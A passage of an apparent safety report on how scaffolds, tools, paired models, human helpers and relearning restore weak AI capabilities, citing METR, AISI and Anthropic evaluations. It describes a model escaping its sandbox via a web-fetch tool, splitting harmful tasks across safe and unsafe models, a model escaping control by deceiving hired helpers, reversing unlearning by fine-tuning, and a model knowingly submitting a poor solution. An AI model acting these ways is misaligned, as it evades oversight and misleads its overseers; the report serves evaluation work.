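One weakness is limited memory. A model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its input, so it loses anything the scaffold leaves out. Scaffolds therefore have the model keep notes or a to-do list, which remain available after older material is removed from the input. Keeping the input short also helps, because models become less reliable as it grows.

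A scaffold can compensate for weak planning by splitting the work into smaller tasks. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a scaffold in which the model writes a plan without access to tools, and a fresh copy of the model then carries it out. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes scaffolds that hand parts of a task to subagents, which are additional copies of a model with their own instructions and records.

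A scaffold can check a model's unreliable steps before anything irreversible happens. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scaffold called Triframe that does this before every action. According to METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

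Scaffolds can cause mistakes of their own. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code and found only at the last step that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR's tester suspected that the model was reluctant to untick items it had marked as done.

### Two measurements by the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute has measured how much scaffolds improve AI performance in software engineering and hacking. For software engineering, it used SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in open-source programs. Over time, it compared the strongest model in a minimal ReAct scaffold with the strongest agent using a scaffold from outside the institute. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds brought "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

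The institute does not say whether this means 40% more successes or 40 percentage points. A system that solved 40% of the problems would reach 56% on the first reading and 80% on the second. The wording suggests a relative increase, as does the institute's use of "percentage points" for its hacking result, but neither is conclusive. Starace cites a separate result from the same period, from a study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the problems, with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. That gain is large on either measure, at 29 percentage points or 88% more problems solved.

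The institute also found that new models in the minimal scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation. So on these problems, someone with an older model and a good scaffold could do better than someone with the newest model and a basic scaffold.

In the institute's latest tests, the two lines had begun to converge. The institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models. A safety argument should distinguish between these explanations, because the gap may still exist on harder tasks if the benchmark is too easy, and it will widen again if the builders are only behind.

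The hacking experiment was better controlled, because it compared two scaffolds on the same model. The staff spent two weeks improving the institute's previous best scaffold. They changed the tool through which the model runs commands, added material on known patterns of attack to its instructions, and reorganised the agent for longer tasks. They then ran the two versions 15 and 10 times, with 2.5 million tokens for each run. The new scaffold raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. (The institute's main text places this gain on its "development set", while the caption to the chart describes the development tasks as separate. If the staff measured the gain on the same tasks they had used for tuning, it is probably somewhat inflated.)

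The reduction in tokens may matter more to an attacker. The institute's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. The same number of tokens would therefore allow nearly eight attempts instead of one, and where failures carry no penalty, the extra attempts also help make up for the model's weakness.

### A worked repair: the Towers of Hanoi

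The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves without making any single move harder.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Developers train these models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers at Apple sampled 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks, which take 31 moves, but its accuracy was close to zero with eight or more, which take at least 255. Other reasoning models' accuracy also collapsed,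 at a different puzzle size for each model. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although most of them had plenty of tokens left.

The researchers then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same point. This suggests that the models couldn't carry out a long procedure without a mistake, even when they were given the procedure.

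Critics objected that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write very long answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, adds that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve and that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty. The objection about length is strong for the largest puzzles, but it can't account for the whole collapse. A budget of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than eight for each move with 13 disks, but about 250 with eight disks, which should be enough to write the moves down. With 10 disks, Claude's first mistake often came around move 100 of 1,023, long before the end of the solution.

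The product rule for chains of steps predicts something similar. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through 10 disks without a mistake. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, which reduces the chance to less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a scaffold they call MAKER to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. Their model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model without special training in reasoning. Each call to the model covers one move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and must return the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold passes these on to the next call and discards the rest of the text, so the model never has to read thousands of its own earlier moves.

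For each move, the scaffold collects several answers and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the scaffold accepts the right move with probability:

P(move) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

The chance of getting all s moves right is this number multiplied by itself s times:

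P(all) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With p = 0.999 and the full million moves, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The gap is this large because each extra vote in the lead cuts the chance of a wrong move by a factor of about a thousand.

The next table gives the lead needed for at least a 95% chance of a perfect solution, and the average number of votes each move then takes, about k/(2p − 1).

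| Chance that one answer is right | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or less | no lead is enough | – |

The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task ten times as long needs very few extra votes per move. But the computation required rises exponentially with the number of moves in a single call, because two long answers rarely match exactly, so the scaffold has to divide the task before voting can work. The method fails when wrong answers are at least as common as right ones, as in the last row of the table.

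Voting also depends on mistakes being independent. The researchers noticed that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its answers tend to be long and badly formatted. MAKER therefore discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the format, and generates another. This improved average accuracy only slightly, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still needed 18 votes, for no obvious reason, but the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

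The designers did part of the work. They made each step a single move, decided which facts each call needed, and wrote the voting rule and the tests for discarding answers. They also supplied the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. Because this strategy determines the right answer for every move, the designers could easily measure the model's error rate and choose k before they started.

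The strategy by itself probably doesn't explain the success, since Shojaee and colleagues also gave their models a method and it didn't help. That comparison is loose, because the two groups used different models and prompts. The model could also have come up with the strategy itself, since Meyerson and colleagues note that it is the one language models suggest most often when they aren't given one. The scaffold helped mainly by dividing the task, keeping track of the disks, and catching mistakes. A short program could also solve the puzzle, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model that can run code has little need for a scaffold that takes a million votes.

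How far this carries over to harmful tasks depends on whether somebody can break them into steps that a model usually gets right. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (ideas and plans) from execution, and they tested execution. In a preliminary experiment, they also let the model divide the task. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into smaller ones, voted on how to split them, solved the parts and combined the answers. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Arithmetic has exact answers that are easy to compare, but two good proposals for a hacking operation may look quite different, which makes the votes hard to count.

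### Models that write their own scaffolds

A person designed MAKER, but models can now do much of the work of designing a scaffold. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model runs a set of tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause. The same model then proposes limited changes to its own scaffold. The system tests these changes, keeps the ones that pass and repeats the cycle, all without changing the model's weights.

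Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, measured how well five leading models can improve a scaffold for another model. The optimising model could rewrite the prompts, tools, memory and program code. It could test its versions on two sets of practice tasks, within a limit on the number of tests, but never saw the tasks that decided its final score. The researchers report the share of the possible improvement that each model achieved:

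g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The third column below shows their best average results, converted back into ordinary scores. The last column shows the best score among five existing scaffolds, which the researchers ran unmodified.

| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Best after optimisation | Best existing scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about business documents) | 34% | 78% | 73% |
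| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed library) | 46% | 76% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 24% | 45% | 61% |
| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | 0% | 45% | 51% |

The starting scaffolds were deliberately basic, and the one for GAIA did not work at all, which makes the gains look larger. A more informative comparison is with existing scaffolds, which the models' scaffolds beat on two benchmarks and lost to on the other two. By August 2026, automatic design was therefore roughly competitive with human-built software, though downloading a good scaffold was sometimes better. Ursekar and colleagues also found that models improved weak scaffolds far more than strong ones, and that the new scaffolds kept only part of their gain with other models.

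The changes were often mundane. In one run on OfficeQA, Claude Opus 5 changed the scaffold to run attempts in parallel and merge their answers, recover tool calls that the target model had written in the wrong format, and stop the target model from answering too early. Claude Opus 5 then raised the number of parallel attempts, one at a time, to six.

A higher score can come from solving the same tasks more often or from solving new ones. The difference matters when a model lacks a skill. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by running each task many times and comparing pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, with pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts.

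In a test on legal cases, an automatically improved scaffold raised a 20-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) by 25 points, putting it 16 points ahead of a 120-billion-parameter model in the basic scaffold. With 64 attempts per case, the gain shrank to 3 points, and the larger model led by 60% to 56%. The new scaffold mostly helped the smaller model solve more reliably the cases it could already solve occasionally. Of the 53 cases out of 100 that the model had solved at least once in the basic scaffold, it solved 49 in the new one, along with 7 others.

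A more reliable weak step may be all an attacker needs, because it raises the chance of completing the whole chain even if the model has learned nothing. One success in 64 attempts should therefore worry an evaluator much more than none.

A model that never succeeds at a task with one scaffold may still succeed with a better one. In another of the tests, an 8-billion-weight model had to answer questions by combining facts from several documents. One question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. In the basic scaffold, the second search simply repeated the question, and the model never found the document it needed in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for a name found in the first search. It found the document 125 times, and the model answered correctly 122 times. A test using only the basic scaffold would have recorded this as a task the model could not do, when the obstacle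 was a badly chosen search.

Cases like this were too rare to make up for a weaker model on hard questions. On the hardest questions in that test, the model solved 71% within 128 attempts with the basic scaffold, and 71% and 73% with the two improved ones. A model four times as large solved 78% with the basic scaffold. None of the 40 candidate scaffolds from one optimisation run let the smaller model beat the larger one on those questions at any number of attempts. Better scaffolds helped more on tasks in which the agent operated simulated apps. They raised success on hard tasks from 83% to between 89% and 92%, and the best matched the result of giving the same model more reasoning time.

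More work on a scaffold doesn't always improve it. *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026) tested one model with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming agent, on 50 software problems. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend. Some of that range may be due to chance, given so few problems, but an evaluator who chose a poor release could have underestimated the model quite badly.

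### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

There is a good argument that scaffolds should matter less as models improve. Developers now train models to plan, check their work and use tools, which scaffolds used to add. If so, a missing skill in a recent model would be harder to repair with a scaffold, because training would already have provided the easy gains.

METR's comparison supports this. METR usually tests models in ReAct or Triframe, and some readers doubted the results because companies have put far more work into products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

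METR found no significant difference between the scaffolds for either model. When it resampled its data many times to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. METR's earlier tests with other models had not shown major improvements either.

The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage, because companies build them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. METR also compared elaborate scaffolds with simpler ones that already had a loop, tools and a memory, so the result shows only that the extra features added little on mostly technical tasks, not that a model could have done the tasks without a scaffold.

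In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two recent models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. These results suggest that the choice of scaffold may have little effect on what a recent model can do but a large enough effect on cost to determine whether someone can afford to use it.

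Starace's results suggest the opposite. He ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. Before collecting the data, he predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models. On the harder questions, it mattered most for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, whose success rate was 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points.

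The 28-point figure excludes the many Claude runs that a software fault stopped in the two more structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the difference for Opus to 14 points, and a comparison limited to questions that every combination completed gave results similar to this lower figure. The ReAct scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. Starace had switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A separate planning stage may help much more when a model has no chance to plan for itself, though nobody can tell from this experiment how much.

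These results indicate that an elaborate scaffold now adds little to a decent simple one on programming tasks, which companies train their models to do, but they don't support the broader claim we started with. There is less evidence for other tasks, where the differences between scaffolds can still be large. Companies have little reason to train for many of the skills that a weakest-link argument relies on, such as staying hidden on a stranger's server, so results from programming are least reassuring for those skills.

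### Separating the model from the scaffold

When a new agent beats an old one, both the model and the scaffold have often changed. The way to separate them is to test every model in every scaffold, as Starace did, with the same tasks, tools and limits. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 50% |
| Newer model | 55% | 60% |

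The old agent scored 30% and the new one 60%, but those two scores show only the total gain of 30 points. The full table shows that the elaborate scaffold adds 20 points to the older model and 5 to the newer one, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between scaffold and model. The scaffold accounts for 20 points and the model for 10 if we change the scaffold first, but the split is 5 and 25 if we change the model first. A report should therefore give all four scores in the table.

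A method that takes less work is to test every model in one plain scaffold. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, does this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, where each model works through a command line in a scaffold called Terminus-2. This is a reasonable way to compare models, though it can favour whichever model suits the scaffold. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in Triframe. How well a scaffold performs also depends on the task. In tests by Ursekar and colleagues, a scaffold called OpenCode was the best of the five existing ones on command-line tasks but the worst on library research.

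Testing a model with a fixed scaffold is not enough for a safety argument, because the model's highest score may come from a scaffold nobody would choose for a fair comparison. The argument also requires results from both single and repeated attempts, since Kim and colleagues found that the scaffold with the best pass@1 did not always solve the most tasks.

Scores alone may still hide the cause of a failure. METR read the records of runs in which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse than its own, and found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. Vats and Golev found that each scaffold had its own typical failures, which appeared with both models, so they could attribute those failures to the scaffold. Reading the records takes a lot of work. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* describes 6,390 records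 from nine models on 71 hacking tasks, and many of the records are more than 10,000 words long.

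## External tools, other models and human helpers

A scaffold mostly helps a model use its existing skills better, while a tool, a second model or a person can take over a step completely. Suppose a model often gets long multiplications wrong. A developer could improve its arithmetic with more training, or connect it to a calculator. The model would then only have to call the calculator when needed, enter the right numbers and read the answer. Its own arithmetic would not improve, so a test without the calculator would still reveal the weakness.

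When a model uses an external tool to make up for a weak capability, it loses that help if it loses access to the tool, whereas an improvement to the weights is kept wherever the weights are copied. This dependence helps defenders if the tool is a rare machine, but not if it is as widely available as a calculator.

### What a tool call still demands

A tool call is one turn of the agent loop. The model writes a request in a set format, such as "calculator: 48,213 × 90,677", and the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.

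The model still has to choose the right tool, frame the request, judge the result and combine it with what it already knows. For a single call, a rough formula is:

P = c × f × t × r + (1 − c) × m

Here c is the chance that the model chooses the tool, f that it frames the request correctly, t that the tool returns the right result, and r that the model interprets the result correctly. If the model doesn't use the tool, it answers correctly with probability m.

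A model that gets only 2% of long multiplications right by itself would get about 92% right with a calculator, assuming invented but plausible values of 0.95 for c, 0.98 for f, 1 for t and 0.99 for r. Doubling its unaided score to 4% would raise the success rate with the calculator by only 0.1 percentage points, so the unaided score hardly matters once the model has the tool.

A specialised scientific program is harder to use. If c is 0.6, f is 0.5 and r is 0.6, the model succeeds only about 19% of the time, even if the program never makes a mistake.

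Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes two tests of tool use. Toolathlon has 108 tasks, such as office work and web research, and offers more than 600 tools in 32 applications. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of its attempts. AutomationBench places an agent in a simulated company with 47 applications, where it must search for the right functions, make dozens of interdependent calls, follow company policies and ignore planted distractions. Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of these workflows, up from 17% for Fable 5. Using many tools over a long job can therefore itself be a weak capability, though it was improving quickly.

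### Naptime and Big Sleep

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which language models did badly. In some of the tests, a model must find a flaw in a short program and write an input that exploits it. Meta's researchers concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought these tests were unrealistically difficult because the model was given a whole source file and had to answer at once, without writing down its reasoning or trying anything out.

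A system called Naptime gave the model a code browser for looking up parts of the program, a Python interpreter, and a debugger that runs the program and shows what is happening inside it. The model could also submit solutions for automatic checking. The interpreter clearly replaced work the model would otherwise do itself, since some tests involved converting whole numbers to 32-bit binary and the model could leave that to Python.

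These are the scores on the buffer overflow tests, in which the model has to make a program write past the end of a block of memory:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
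| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Glazunov and Brand advertised an improvement of up to 20 times, based on Meta's published score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo and the 1.00 it reached in Naptime with repeated attempts. The improvement is fivefold with 20 attempts on both sides and about 35-fold with one. Naptime also gave the models room to reason and up to 16 steps per attempt, so the tools don't account for all of the improvement.

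The gain was smaller on a second group of tests, in which the model had to make a more complicated program crash. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 in 20 attempts with Naptime, but many of the programs had an easy, unintended way to crash. After the researchers removed this flaw, the score fell to 0.55. The model scored 0.32 with the original prompt, the same number of attempts and the same software for detecting crashes.

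GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools on the buffer overflow tests. To benefit, a model had to request the source code, write working Python, run the program and report the result, and smaller models struggled to do all of this reliably in one run. The poor results were also partly due to an unclear prompt rather than an inability to use the tools. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

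Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. In October 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Big Sleep, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

The researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems. This important step spared the agent most of the work of deciding where to look.

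The agent's record also shows what good tool use involves. Its first test failed because this copy of SQLite lacked an extension. The model read the error message, searched the code for a substitute, and rewrote the test. Its theory about the flaw was still vague, and the bug it eventually hit was slightly different from the one it had been looking for. But the researchers had given it a version of SQLite with internal checks switched on, so the bug caused an obvious crash. The model explained the problem clearly only after the crash. It didn't need to know in advance which of its ideas was right, because it could test them in the debugger.

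These results are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a more recent security benchmark. The 2024 experiments are still useful because they changed the tools while keeping the weights the same.

### Scores with and without tools

Recent models show that the value of tools depends heavily on the task. Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both ways on several benchmarks:

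| Benchmark | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading specialised charts) | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD (writing code that recreates a machine part from pictures) | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions) | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| ArXivMath (research-level mathematics) | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GDP.pdf (working with professional documents) | 85.4% | 85.1% |

The BenchCAD score measures how much the volume of the model's part overlaps with the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

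On Chartography, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.6% without tools, and an evaluator might reasonably have concluded that it lacked chart-reading skill. It scored 83.0% when it could crop the image and analyse it in a small computer environment. These tools also reduced its deficit to Fable 5.1 from 13 points to about 3, because they replaced much of the skill on which the two models differed.

On BenchCAD, by contrast, Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored almost the same without tools (0.376 and 0.366), but tools raised Fable 5 to 0.675 and Opus 5 to 0.821. An evaluator could not have predicted from the unaided scores which model would benefit more, and would have had to test both with tools to find out.

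The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was much smaller, even though the model could search the web and run code. The exam's designers chose questions that a quick search would not answer. Stronger models also gained less. GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them, a gain of 10.8 points, compared with 8.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.1 for Fable 5.1, according to figures R&D World (2026) collected from the developers. This is only partly because the stronger models had fewer wrong answers left to correct, since tools reduced the number of wrong answers by about 18% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Fable 5.1. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests.

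The scores may already be out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports further improvements in reasoning and vision.

A tool can also give a model capabilities its designers didn't intend. In internal tests, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for fetching any web address could use public web services to run its own code outside the sandbox. For the exam, Anthropic therefore limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results. Anyone arguing that a model is safe because it can't run code would have to consider routes like this one, as well as whether the model has a code interpreter.

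### A partial repair in biology

Tools sometimes fix one weak step but not the next. The AI Security Institute found this in a biological design task that required models to find several components in online databases and put them together in the right order. With web search and specialist software, models could find the components even when the instructions did not name them, but they still struggled to complete a design, partly because they put the components in the wrong order.

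Searching removed the need to remember the components, but nothing in the set-up replaced the skill of assembling them. As in the earlier example with two weak steps, the first repair may leave the overall chance of success low but make a second repair much more valuable.

The models in the institute's tests could not assemble the components by December 2025, when it published the result. That failure is reassuring only if nothing else can do this step, but a better program, another model or a user with the right training might be able to.

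### Other models

A second model can supply a skill that the first one lacks, or do what the first one refuses to do. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes attackers who split a harmful task between two models. A strong, well-behaved model does the difficult but harmless-looking parts, and a weaker model with poor safeguards does the easy but openly malicious parts. In experiments on several kinds of misuse, the combinations succeeded much more often than either model did alone. A person can divide the task, or the weaker model can do it by writing harmless-looking questions for the stronger one.

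In a simple example, a strong model completes the difficult part of a task 90% of the time but goes along with the malicious part only 1% of the time. A weak model completes the difficult part 5% of the time and the malicious part 90% of the time. If the two parts are independent, the strong model alone completes the whole task in 0.9% of attempts and the weak model alone in 4.5%. If the strong model does the difficult part and the weak model does the malicious part, they complete the task in 81% of attempts. If splitting the task and passing on the results works only 70% of the time, they still complete it in about 57%.

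Separate tests would have correctly found each model safe on its own, but the strong model's refusals and the weak model's incompetence protected people only as long as nobody used the models together.

Extra copies of the same model are less likely to make up for a weak capability, since they all have the same weaknesses. On a test of rebuilding programs from scratch, Anthropic found that a team of five Fable 5.1 agents reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent took, but used more tokens. A lead agent that could create its own helpers achieved the highest final score, so teamwork improved results as well as speed. Even so, adding copies may not help with a step the model cannot do.

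### People

In most kinds of misuse, a person works with the model from the start, and the model has to supply only what that person lacks. A chemist who can't program needs different help from a programmer who has never worked in a laboratory, so a model that is useless to one may be enough for the other. What the two can do together is limited by the weakest step after they have divided the work, and the model's own weakest skill is a poor guide to that.

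Some of the steps that models do worst, such as passing a bank's identity checks, are easy for people. A user can also handle laboratory equipment for a model that has no body. People can contribute judgement too, as the Big Sleep researchers did when they chose which code changes the agent should examine.

The AI Security Institute has also measured how much models help people. It compared non-experts who used frontier models with a group that had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for a demanding biological procedure were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The resulting change in success rate depends on how often the internet-only group succeeded. A 20% success rate would rise to 54% with a model, and a 2% rate would rise to about 9%. A written protocol must still be carried out in a laboratory, and a separate trial with laboratory novices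 examined that practical work.

Anthropic defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons partly by whom the model would help. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace rare experts, whom Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but, with some uncertainty, not the higher one. Under definitions like these, a model can count as dangerous even if it can't complete the task alone.

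A model trying to escape human control may have no willing accomplice. It would then have to hire, persuade or deceive someone, which could fail, and that person might report the model. So if a model lacks a capability that any helpful human could supply, that is stronger evidence that it can't act alone than that it can't be misused.

### Rare equipment, restricted data and the source of the risk

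Some missing steps require resources that few people can get. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) discusses combining a model with specialised hardware, government expertise or classified data as one of several ways to improve a system without a better model. For example, a model that is bad at finding software flaws doesn't need that skill if its user already has a secret list of such flaws.

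Developers cannot easily test for this, because they do not have the secret data or the equipment. Goemans and colleagues admit that the size of the effect is very hard to estimate. They cite the survey by Davidson and colleagues as evidence that specialised data can produce gains equivalent to 1,000 times more training compute. That figure seems a poor guide to what classified technical data would add, since the survey's estimates for scientific text alone varied more than tenfold.

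In cases like these, the model may not be the dangerous part. A government with a secret list of flaws could exploit them without any AI. Google Project Zero had a similar doubt about its success with Big Sleep. It thought that a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many generated inputs until something breaks, would probably find flaws at least as well if it were built for the particular target. However, an existing fuzzer had failed to find the SQLite flaw in 150 hours of processor time, so someone would first have had to build a better one.

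To find out how much the model contributes, an evaluator needs to measure success with the resource alone, the model alone, and both together. Suppose a group succeeds 30% of the time with a rare machine and 33% when it also has a model. The machine is then the main source of risk, and restricting the model would reduce that risk very little. Suppose instead that success is 3% with the machine, 2% with the model and 40% with both. The risk then comes mainly from the combination, and removing either one would prevent most of the harm.

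The Naptime results are a partial test of this kind, because four models had the same tools. On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 in 20 attempts and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00, so the tools alone cannot explain GPT-4 Turbo's score. Goemans and colleagues consider a related objection, that the underlying model still limits what any addition can achieve. They accept that the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They answer that as widely available models improve, more people will be able to do dangerous things with them, even if access to the most capable systems stays just as limited.

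The case for blaming the added resource is strongest when the resource is secret or rare, because its owners can guard it and are often dangerous even without a model. The case is much weaker for debuggers, search engines and code interpreters, which anyone could use long before language models existed. If adding a model to these tools makes a harmful task feasible, the model made the difference.

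## Restoring knowledge that was filtered out or unlearned

Developers sometimes make a model weak at a dangerous subject on purpose. This ought to be a good case for the weakest-link argument, because the developer chooses the missing skill and can check that it is gone, rather than relying on a gap that training happened to leave. Developers usually remove knowledge, such as specialised facts about pathogens, and they do this in two main ways. Data filtering removes text about the subject from the training data before training starts. Unlearning trains a finished model further until it stops answering questions about the subject correctly.

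Someone who wants to restore the knowledge can let the model look it up through retrieval, or try fine-tuning the model on a small amount of related text, which is called relearning. Relearning is far easier if the developer only suppressed the knowledge, leaving it in the weights, than if the developer removed it.

### Removed or only suppressed

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a small language model then classified which of those to discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. If a filter catches everything relevant, the facts never influence the weights, and the model can only infer them from the remaining text. Real filters miss some documents, so some of the facts usually remain in the training data.

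Unlearning has to change weights that already store the knowledge. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, so the model becomes less likely to produce passages about the subject. Other methods disrupt the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) when it processes text about the subject, or train the model on wrong answers. Developers aim for a model that fails questions on the subject but still does well on everything else. However, a low score doesn't show whether the facts are gone or just inaccessible.

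Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offered a precise definition of removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer (1948) only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been 1949. In symbols:

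I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about the answer from the weights.

They approximated this with an experiment, mostly on Llama 3, Meta's open model with 8 billion weights. They retrained the unlearned model on 628 multiple-choice questions with their answers, then tested it on 157 others. They chose the questions so that knowing some answers would not help with the others, so a model that had really lost the facts should improve almost not at all on the test questions.

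On held-out questions about facts from the model's main training, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, since the questions were multiple-choice, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

Deeb and Roger also checked the method on invented birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31% accuracy after retraining, so the retraining was not teaching it the answers. In another model, they stored the birthdays in the first half of the layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

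The results were less clear when a model learned birthdays through fine-tuning and then underwent ordinary unlearning. Two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. Facts from a brief fine-tune may be easier to erase than facts from the main training, so a developer who tests unlearning on freshly taught facts could overestimate how well it works.

### Sixteen training steps

Much less retraining can be enough to restore the knowledge. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model of the same size. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge (guessing scores about 25%). They then fine-tuned the models for at most 16 steps (updates of the weights), using no more than 128 examples.

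The table shows four of the eight methods. The attacks on the model's internals include fine-tuning and direct changes to its activations. The last column measures how well the model writes answers before any attack.

| Method | WMDP-Bio score | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on internals | Writing quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
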